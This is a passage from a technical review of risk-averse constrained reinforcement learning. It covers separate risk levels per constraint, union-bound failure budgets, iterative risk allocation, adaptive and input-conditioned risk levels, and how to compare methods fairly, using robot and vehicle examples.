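The choice between one level of risk aversion and several also arises when there are multiple costs. Suppose a delivery robot has limits of 25 on collision damage and 100 on battery use. Exceeding the battery limit means waiting at a charger, while a collision may injure someone. Using a single tail fraction for both costs applies the same level of risk aversion to both failures.

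The designer wants to allow a route on which the robot never collides and uses 80 units of charge, except in a tenth of runs, when it uses 130. She wants to forbid another route that always uses 80 units but has a collision with damage of 500 in 1% of runs. For $q$ of 0.1 or more, the first route's battery CVaR is $80+5/q$, which meets the limit only if $q$ is at least 0.25. The second route's damage CVaR is $5/q$, which breaks the limit only if $q$ is below 0.2. No shared $q$ can therefore allow the first route and forbid the second, the same conflict that reward and cost had in the modified three-policy example. Using $q=0.1$ for damage and the mean for the battery achieves both.

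### A risk measure for each constraint

Some formulations already allow this choice. Montenegro and colleagues write the risk of cost $i$ as

$$\min_{\eta_i}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(C_i,\eta_i)\bigr]+g_i(\eta_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the total cost of a run and $\eta_i$ is an extra number that training adjusts along with the policy. The functions $f_i$ and $g_i$ determine the risk measure, and their index means that each constraint can have its own pair.

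| Risk measure | $f_i(C,\eta)$ | $g_i(\eta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $C$ | 0 |
| Mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance | $(1-2\kappa\eta)\,C+\kappa C^2$ | $\kappa\eta^2$ |
| CVaR at tail fraction $q$ | $(C-\eta)^+/q$ | $\eta$ |
| Probability of reaching $n$ | 1 if $C\ge n$, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The robot would use the third row for damage and the first for its battery. The objective also has its own pair of functions, so risk aversion can differ across the reward and the costs.

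The proof that the algorithm converges to the best permissible policy covers constraints on expected costs, but Montenegro and colleagues warn that it does not hold for risk measures in general. The choice of measure also affects a common technique for reducing noise in the policy update, which credits each action only with the costs that come after it. They report that this technique works fully for the mean, partly for mean-variance, and not at all for CVaR or a probability. A designer therefore has a practical reason to keep the mean for any constraint that does not need a stricter measure.

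### A trust-region method with one risk level

Several risk-averse constraints can share one risk level. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) presents SDAC, an algorithm that gives each constraint its own limit $d_k$ but uses one tail fraction for all of them. SDAC uses WCSAC's formula for the risk of a cost, but applies it to the total cost from the start of a run.

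At each update, SDAC searches a trust region, a small neighborhood of the current policy, for the highest-reward policy that meets every constraint. It does this without Lagrange multipliers. If the trust region contains no such policy, SDAC solves a small quadratic program to find the shortest recovery step that lowers the violated constraints and keeps the others satisfied. An older approach repairs one violated constraint at a time, so fixing the second may undo progress on the first. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated recovery steps satisfy all constraints in finite time if the constraints are smooth and convex and the steps are small enough.

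The experiments with several constraints used two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, which had to follow speed commands while staying upright, keeping their bodies high enough and placing their feet on time. On average, SDAC met all three constraints in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method. But these tests used $q=1$, so every constraint was on the mean. The tests with $q=0.25$ used Safety Gym tasks with a single constraint, where SDAC had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method. The main experiments therefore never combine several constraints with risk aversion or vary its level by constraint.

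It would be easy to give each constraint its own risk level, because each one enters the update through its own value and gradient, and the critics learn each cost's distribution, which does not depend on $q$. The balance constraint could use $q=0.05$, which adds 2.06 standard deviations to its mean cost, while the foot-timing constraint used only its mean cost.

### The union bound and the even split

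A designer may have only an overall tolerance, such as a 5% chance that anything goes wrong during a run. A joint chance constraint expresses it for $m$ costs:

$$P(Z_1>d_1\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ Z_m>d_m)\le\Delta.$$

Using the same tail fraction for every constraint does not enforce a total failure budget. If three constraints each allow a 5% chance of failure, up to 15% of runs can violate at least one of them.

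*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the joint constraint as hard to solve directly, so most work approximates it. A common approximation starts from the probability of either of two failures $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)+P(B).$$

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it extends to any number of failures. If constraint $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, and the shares $\delta_i$ add up to at most $\Delta$, the joint constraint holds. The even split sets every share to $\Delta/m$. A limit on the probability of failure is a limit on VaR, so $\delta_i$ is the tail fraction of constraint $i$. Dividing the budget therefore means choosing a risk level for each constraint.

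Suppose a robot must keep its position below two bounds, and its error in each direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To fail with probability at most $\delta_i$, it has to aim for a point that is at least

$$\sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_i)$$

short of the bound. With a total of 5%, the even split gives each constraint 2.5% and a margin of 1.96 standard deviations. If the best path stays so far from the second bound that a share of 0.1% is enough, the first can have 4.9%, and its margin shrinks to 1.65. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot can aim for a point 16.5 centimetres from the first bound instead of 19.6. The second constraint now needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, which the path already leaves.

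With only two constraints, little more can be gained, because even the full 5% requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations. The possible gain grows with the number of constraints. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring risk from AI systems, includes an even split over three components and $T$ future steps. At $T=20$ and a total of 5%, each of the 60 shares is 0.083%. If the errors were normally distributed, each share would require a margin of 3.14 standard deviations, almost twice what a single binding constraint needs. *CENTRY* recommends the even split when there is no principled reason to favour one component or step, but notes that it need not be efficient.

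The union bound can also waste part of the budget, because it ignores failures that happen together. If two constraints each fail independently in 2.5% of runs, at least one fails in 4.94% of runs, which uses almost the whole 5% budget. When the two always fail together, that figure drops to 2.5% and half the budget goes unused. A different split cannot recover that half as long as the shares have to add up to 5%.

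### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use a racing car to explain the advantage of an uneven split. A driver who must limit the chance of hitting a wall during the whole race gains time by driving close to the wall at corners, but not on straights. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

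Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds such a split in a loop:

1. Start with the even split.
2. Convert the shares into margins and compute the best plan that respects them.
3. Find the slack constraints, those whose margins the plan does not touch. Reduce each one's share to $\alpha\delta_i+(1-\alpha)p_i$, where $p_i$ is its actual probability of failure under the plan and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.
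4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the binding constraints, and return to step 2 until the plan stops improving.

With two constraints, $\alpha=0.3$ and an actual probability that stays at 0.1% for the slack constraint, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Share of binding constraint | Share of slack constraint | Margin of binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.50% | 2.50% | 1.96 |
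| 1 | 4.18% | 0.82% | 1.73 |
| 2 | 4.68% | 0.32% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 4.84% | 0.16% | 1.66 |
| Limit | 4.90% | 0.10% | 1.65 |

The plan never gets worse from one round to the next, because reducing a slack share keeps the current plan allowed and enlarging a binding share only adds options. The loop can still stop short of the best split, since it ends when every constraint binds, even if moving risk between them would help. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, prove that finding the best split is a convex problem for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, a convex objective and a total failure budget of at most 50%. Even then, the loop is not guaranteed to find the best split.

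### How much reallocation gains

Ono and Williams planned the depth of an underwater vehicle over 20 time steps. The vehicle had to stay close to the seafloor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it.

| Method | Average altitude | Chance of hitting the seafloor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
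| Particle control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

Particle control, which plans with random samples, gave the lowest altitude but exceeded the permitted risk. The best permissible altitude therefore lies between 51.1 and 55.2, and iterative allocation was within 10% of it. In the second paper, control effort averaged 0.091 with iterative allocation and 0.350 with ellipsoidal relaxation over 237 random problems with the same 5% limit.

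Neither comparison measures the gain over the even split. Ellipsoidal relaxation encloses the errors of the whole run in one ellipsoid, a higher-dimensional version of the ellipse in COP-Q. Ono and Williams describe it as spreading risk uniformly over the steps, but it can be far more cautious than an even split of the union bound. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of a 20-dimensional normal distribution extends 5.6 standard deviations in each direction, whereas dividing 5% evenly over 20 steps requires a margin of 2.8 standard deviations. Much of the improvement from 99.3 to 55.2 may therefore come from the union bound. The first paper plots the loop's progress on one problem, on an axis that runs from 82 to 88. If the plot includes the first round, which uses the even split, reallocation improved that plan by at most 7%.

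*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) compares an even split with iterative allocation in planning a rendezvous between two spacecraft, with a 3% limit on the total chance of failure. The true chance of failure was far below the limit with the even split and very close to it with iterative allocation. The even split therefore left allowed risk unused, though this does not necessarily mean that it performed worse.

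*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) reports results for a small planning problem in which margins come from data. Four time steps share a failure budget of 22%. An even split gives each step 5.5%, while a rising split goes from 4% at the first step to 7% at the last. Compared with the even split, the rising split increased the average control input by about 5%, from 0.333 to 0.349, and the mean violation from 0.012 to 0.017. A falling split, from 7% to 4%, lowered the average control input. An uneven split therefore helps only if it gives more of the risk to the steps where the plan benefits from it.

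All these comparisons move risk between constraints whose violation is equally bad, but for the delivery robot a collision is worse than a battery overrun. If its collision limit binds and its battery limit is slack, iterative allocation with a joint budget of 5% can raise the permitted chance of a collision from 2.5% to 4.9% in exchange for a lower permitted chance of a battery overrun. The total stays the same, but the outcome is more dangerous. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allows several chance constraints, each with its own total to divide. A designer could then give all collisions a total of 0.1% and all battery overruns a total of 5%, and iterative allocation would never trade collision risk for battery risk.

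### Failure budgets with learned values

The union bound makes no assumption about the environment or the policy, so it applies to a CMDP unchanged. Reinforcement learning can even do without the explicit shares. If the designer is free to choose them, shares that cover every constraint and add up to $\Delta$ exist exactly when

$$P(Z_1>d_1)+\dots+P(Z_m>d_m)\le\Delta.$$

An agent can enforce this by adding 1 to a new cost each time a run breaks one of the limits, and keeping the mean of that cost below $\Delta$. This is an ordinary constraint with one multiplier, and maximising reward under it divides the risk among the limits. The agent needs the running total of each cost in its state, as with the budget of Ghosh and Moharrami. The control methods need explicit shares because they must convert those shares into margins before computing a plan.

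The survey of constraint formulations describes a similar additive approximation for avoiding unsafe states. Adding up the probability of being unsafe at each step gives the expected number of unsafe steps, which can be much larger than the probability of an unsafe run. If 0.1% of runs each spend 50 steps in an unsafe state, they use up a 5% failure budget.

Small probabilities are harder to estimate with learned values. In the control examples, the margin follows from a known normal distribution. If the agent knows only the mean and standard deviation of an error, the margin that works for every distribution is $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations, where $\delta$ is the constraint's share of the failure budget. This is 6.2 for a share of 2.5%, 4.4 for 4.9% and 31.6 for 0.1%. Reallocation would help the first constraint more than in the normal case, but the second would have to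 be at least 31.6 standard deviations from its bound to use the 0.1% share. *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2022) adapts the loop to uncertain distributions and points out that the selected risk need not equal the actual risk.

An agent could estimate the probabilities from test runs instead. To show with 95% confidence that a constraint fails in less than 2.5% of runs, it needs about 120 runs without a failure. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If it estimates 0.1% but the true probability is 1%, giving 4.9% to the other constraint allows a total of 5.9%. *CENTRY* subtracts a calibration error from every share to allow for such errors. With 60 shares of 0.083%, the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.083 percentage points for any of each share to remain.

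The guarantee that each round is at least as good as the last also depends on finding the best plan in every round. A linear programming solver can find it in a fraction of a second. A reinforcement learning agent would have to train further each time, and might end up with a worse policy despite having more room to improve.

The closest work in reinforcement learning tunes the constraint margins directly. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) train a bioprocess controller on a learned model that also predicts its own uncertainty. They tighten each constraint in proportion to that uncertainty and use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for slow trials, to find how much tightening each constraint needs for the joint limit to hold. The search has one dimension per constraint, and testing each candidate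 setting requires training a policy with it. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) also chooses its margins by black-box optimisation. Both methods set a separate level of caution for each constraint, but neither moves risk between explicit shares of the failure budget.

Other researchers avoid splitting the budget. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) solves the joint problem by dynamic programming, choosing at random among several policies. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), the best policy can depend on the past as well as the current state, and solving the problem over an infinite horizon without conservative approximations remains an open challenge. The budget cannot be split evenly over an infinite horizon, because each step's share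 would be zero. Shares that shrink geometrically can add up to 5%, but the margins then grow without limit if the errors are normally distributed and constant in size.

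## Choosing and adapting the levels

Giving each objective its own level means there are more settings to search. With $k$ candidate values for each of $m$ objectives, a designer has $k^m$ combinations to try, compared with $k$ settings for a single shared level. For one reward and two costs with ten candidate values each, that is 1,000 combinations instead of 10. At five training runs per setting, trying them all takes 5,000 runs instead of 50.

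A larger search is also more likely to pick a setting that scored well by chance. Suppose every combination has a true mean return of 50, returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10, and the designer averages five runs per combination. The best of ten shared levels then appears to earn 56.9 on average, and the best of 1,000 combinations 64.5. On average, this difference disappears when the designer retrains both winners with new random seeds.

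The same effect is more dangerous for costs. Suppose every setting has a true mean cost of 27, the limit is 25, and the measured average has a standard error of 2. Each setting has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit. With ten settings, the chance that at least one appears safe is 82%. With 1,000, about 160 appear safe, and the designer picks the one with the highest reward. Estimates of tail cost are even noisier, because at $q=0.1$ only ten of 100 test runs determine the CVaR.

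### Requirements and tuning

The search shrinks if a safety requirement fixes the cost levels. If the operator demands that the worst tenth of runs average a cost of at most 25, then $q=0.1$ and $d=25$ are set before training. If both costs are fixed like this, the designer in the example has ten reward levels to try instead of 1,000 combinations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also puts safety before reward, for a limit on VaR. The agent should first satisfy a bound on the probability of exceeding the cost limit, and only then maximise reward.

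A higher reward does not justify relaxing a cost level. Relaxing it can only enlarge the set of permitted policies, so under exact optimisation the best attainable reward never falls, whether or not the new level is safe. In the original three-policy example, relaxing the cost level from $q=0.1$ to $q=0.5$ while keeping the mean for the reward raises the mean reward from 92 to 110, but only by admitting policy C, whose worst tenth of runs costs five times the limit. Among the WCSAC agents described earlier, the $q=0.9$ agent had the highest return, but the worst tenth of its runs cost about twice the limit.

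Some cost settings correct for errors instead of expressing a requirement, such as the penalty $\beta_C$ on critic disagreement and, often, the set of environments in robust training. A designer can reasonably lower $\beta_C$ if fresh test runs still meet the requirement, but the evidence must come from the costs. Iterative risk allocation likewise leaves the total failure budget unchanged.

### Relaxing caution as the environment becomes known

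Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, relax the cost level during deployment for a reason unrelated to reward. They train an agent in many simulated environments, along with an encoder that summarises recorded transitions as a short vector $z$ describing the current environment. The policy takes $z$ as an input. After $N$ transitions in the real environment, the agent's estimate of $z$ is off by an average distance $\epsilon(N)$, and Han and Feng bound the mean cost of the risk-neutral policy by

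$$J_C\le d+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $L_c$ measures how quickly the cost changes with $z$. If the limit is 10 and the last term is 3, the mean cost could reach 13, so the agent needs enough extra caution to lower it by 3. It gets this by scoring costs on the worst share $q$ of outcomes. Simulations run beforehand determine which $q$ goes with each amount of data, and $q$ rises as the estimate improves.

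Only the cost level varies here, and the reward stays at its mean. The requirement, a mean cost of at most $d$, never changes. CAL's penalty is similar in that it shrinks as the cost critics' estimates get closer together.

Han and Feng tested the trained agents in 64 new environments per task, with a cost limit of 10 in a navigation task and 20 in a driving task:

| Method | Reward, navigation | Cost, navigation | Reward, driving | Cost, driving |
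|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cost level | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Training in one environment | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |

They also ran the navigation agent without the adaptation, so it was risk-neutral from the start. Its cost began above the limit and fell as the agent collected data. With the adaptation on, the cost stayed below the limit throughout, and $q$ settled near 0.75, where relaxing it further had almost no effect on the cost.

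With adaptation, the guarantee holds only if the real environment lies within the range of the training environments, the policy meets its limit in simulation, and the agent has seen enough real transitions for a safe $q$ to be certain to exist. The guarantee therefore does not cover the first moments of deployment. It also does not cover the tests, because Han and Feng deliberately drew the test environments from outside the training distribution. The low costs in those tests are experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

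### Policies that take the risk level as an input

A designer can avoid retraining for every level by giving the level to the policy as an input. In *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Park and Woo give the policy a whole risk measure as an input. Their method, GRIPS, covers any measure that is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return, including CVaR and the Wang transform. An earlier method could vary the parameter of one family of measures but could not handle CVaR and the median together.

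GRIPS represents a risk measure by a short vector plus one number $c$, the average quantile level weighted by the measure. For the mean, $c=0.5$; for CVaR at tail fraction $q$, $c=q/2$. During training, a generative network proposes random measures, with $c$ capped because very optimistic measures can destabilise learning. The agent collects each run under one random measure and updates its critic and policy under another. At deployment, the user supplies a measure, the network encodes it, and the policy acts on it without further training. In locomotion, finance and driving tasks, Yoo and colleagues report results comparable to those of agents trained separately for each measure. GRIPS often did better when the task required exploration during training and risk aversion during testing.

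In GRIPS, the level of risk aversion toward reward varies. The method has no separate cost, so it has no second level to vary and no safety guarantee to preserve. Judging by its title, the nearest constrained counterpart is *Conditional Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed ORAC.

In principle, a single trained constrained policy could take both $q_R$ and $q_C$ as inputs and cover the whole grid of levels. The Lagrange multiplier would have to depend on the levels too. Suppose the limit is 25, and the policy's cost score is 15 at a lenient level and 30 at a strict one. A single multiplier updated on the average of 22.5 would fall, even though the policy violates the limit at the strict level. The designer would also need to test the chosen pair of levels, because a network that performs well on average over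 many levels can fail at an extreme one.

### Choosing among trained policies with a bandit

Another option is to train several policies and let the agent find out which suits its surroundings. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, did this with a four-legged robot. They trained policies in simulation to maximise the mean return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a floor. The floor rises with the policy's recent returns during training, so it is not a fixed safety requirement.

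No level was best in all eight altered simulations. The most cautious policy, at $q=0.05$, had nearly twice the mean and tail return of ordinary PPO when the robot's velocity readings drifted or its commands arrived late. A level of 0.25 did best with altered friction, and PPO did best on an incline.

On the real robot, a bandit algorithm chose among $q=0.05$, $q=0.25$ and PPO. A bandit repeatedly picks one of several options, observes its payoff and balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. After trying each policy $k$ once, this one picks the policy with the highest value of

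$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\,v_k\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}}+\frac{3B\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ and $v_k$ are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, $N_k$ is how often the bandit has used it, $B$ is the range of possible returns and $\delta_e$ is a small error probability that shrinks over time. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty.

Zeng and Dixit first tested each policy in 15 trials per surface. Every policy succeeded on flat ground. The grass surface was turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

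| Policy | Reward/s, flat | Success, ramp | Reward/s, ramp | Success, grass | Reward/s, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0.05$ | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| $q=0.25$ | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

They then ran the bandit seven times on each surface. Within about two minutes it settled on the policy with the highest reward rate, which was PPO on flat ground and $q=0.25$ on the ramp. On grass it divided its choices almost evenly between $q=0.25$ and PPO, and dropped $q=0.05$, the policy with which the robot stayed upright most often. That policy's lead is uncertain because it amounts to about four trials out of 15, but the bandit could not have responded to a larger lead either, since its only input is the reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their rule does not account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies with a low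 reward. The bonus also discourages caution, because it is larger for policies with more variable returns.

The bandit therefore adapts only the reward's level, and it has no safety guarantee. The same rule would relax the cost level to improve reward if the policies differed in their cost levels. A designer could instead train every policy to the same cost requirement, vary only $q_R$ and let the bandit choose among them. Even then, policies that meet the requirement in simulation might not meet it on the new terrain, and the bandit has to try each policy there before it can reject any.

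### Reacting to the cost so far

An agent can also keep its levels of risk aversion fixed and adapt its behaviour during a run. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy an extra input, the quantile level of the cost accumulated so far. If the agent reaches a junction with a cost of 14, and 90% of its runs reach that junction with a lower cost, the quantile level is 0.9. The policy can then take fewer risks after a high-cost start and more after a low-cost one.

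In a small example with a cost limit of 15, they compared the best policies with and without the accumulated cost as an input. Under a limit on the mean cost, both earn a reward of 15.00. Under a CVaR limit at $q=0.1$, the best policy earns 9.40 without the input and 13.93 with it. The stricter cost level therefore reduces the reward by 5.60 without the input and by 1.07 with it, and the objective is the mean reward in both cases. A designer who saw only the 5.60 reduction might attribute it to the stricter level, when it comes mostly from ignoring the accumulated cost.

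Their algorithm, RAC, learns the distribution of past costs with a critic that it can invert, so that a cost goes in and a quantile level comes out. To turn the limit on a whole run into a limit at each state, it uses an inequality that amounts to the union bound of the previous section. If the past cost stays below $a$ in 95% of runs and the future cost stays below $b$ in 95%, the total stays below $a+b$ in at least 90%. This is safe but can be wasteful, as the tests in Safety Gym suggest. The limit was 25, and the CVaR is at the $q$ used in training:

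| Task | $q$ | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, RAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 39.4 | 15.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | −3.1 | 32.0 | 16.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | −3.7 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.9 | 14.0 | −5.2 | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −22.5 | 42.8 | 12.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | −28.8 | 46.2 | 13.0 |

RAC met every limit, but it left between a fifth and two thirds of the cost budget unused and earned less reward than WCSAC in every row.

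The designer can set RAC's cost level while keeping the reward at its mean. The guarantee on cost is approximate: if an update changes no action's probability by more than a fraction $\delta$, the new policy's CVaR is at most $d/(1-\delta)$ plus an error term. The error term vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks only if the policy also becomes less sensitive to the accumulated cost, but the method is designed to make the policy sensitive to it. In a simulated data centre where no run was supposed to exceed the budget, 11.8% of RAC's runs did. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, object more generally that methods built on cost estimates can be too aggressive or too conservative, and penalise the reward on augmented states instead.

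### Policies that take the multiplier as an input

In *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Heo and colleagues train one policy for many values of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The algorithm draws a random $\lambda$ for each training run and gives it to the policy and the critics. For optimal policies, the mean cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The agent can therefore find a suitable $\lambda$ after training by bisection, trying a higher value if the cost critic predicts a cost above the limit and a lower one otherwise.

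The agent can repeat this search as its surroundings change. Lee, Heo and colleagues trained it in a navigation task with eight hazards and tested it with four and with twelve. With twelve hazards, basing the search on the agent's latest observations instead of stored training data lowered the cost from 36.6 to 33.2 and the reward from 13.4 to 11.1. With four hazards, it raised the cost from 12.4 to 17.2 and the reward from 24.2 to 25.8. On a real wheeled robot, the method had a cost of 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three other methods with similar rewards.

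None of this changes a conservatism level, since reward and cost both stay at their means. The search also relies on the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the cost in a new environment, bisection chooses a multiplier that is too low. Lee, Heo and colleagues add that training is unsafe, because random multipliers keep producing reckless runs until training ends, and that they treat only one constraint. With two constraints, there would be two multipliers and no single ordering to bisect.

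Other methods take the cost limit as the input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2023) does so for agents that collect their own data, and *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. These methods also don't change the risk measure.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether separate levels are worth using, a practitioner needs results for a grid of reward and cost levels that includes the shared settings. The following grid is for the variant of the three-policy example in which C has a cost of 50 in 3% of runs. Each cell contains the policy that the pair of levels selects, and the shared settings on the diagonal are in bold.

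| | Reward $q=1$ | Reward $q=0.5$ | Reward $q=0.25$ | Reward $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $q=1$ | **C** | C | C | C |
| Cost $q=0.5$ | C | **C** | C | C |
| Cost $q=0.25$ | C | C | **C** | C |
| Cost $q=0.1$ | B | B | B | **A** |

Only the reward level changes along a row, and only the cost level changes down a column. B appears only off the diagonal, so an experiment limited to the four shared levels would show just a jump from C to A.

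Each cell should report the mean and the tail of both reward and cost. The practitioner first removes every cell that violates the requirement. If the worst tenth of runs must cost at most 10, C is removed even though its mean cost is only 1.5, and A is the only shared option left. B has a higher mean reward than A, but A has the better reward tail, so the table needs a column for each measure.

Every method must have the same tuning budget. Sixteen cells with five training runs each use 80 runs, so the shared setting should also get 80. Those runs are best used to test 16 shared levels, because a finer search may find an intermediate level that suits both objectives, as it did in the original example. COP-Q has a single $\beta$, which should also be tested at 16 values. Each method's best setting should then be retrained on new seeds, and the final comparison should use only those runs.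 Everything else, such as the number of critics, the updates per step of experience and the initial multiplier, should be identical across the cells.

The same comparison should include adaptive methods and count all their training experience and costs. A policy that takes its level as an input should get the same total training experience as the 80 separate runs. For a bandit or an agent that relaxes its cost level during deployment, the costs incurred while it adapts should count towards the limit.
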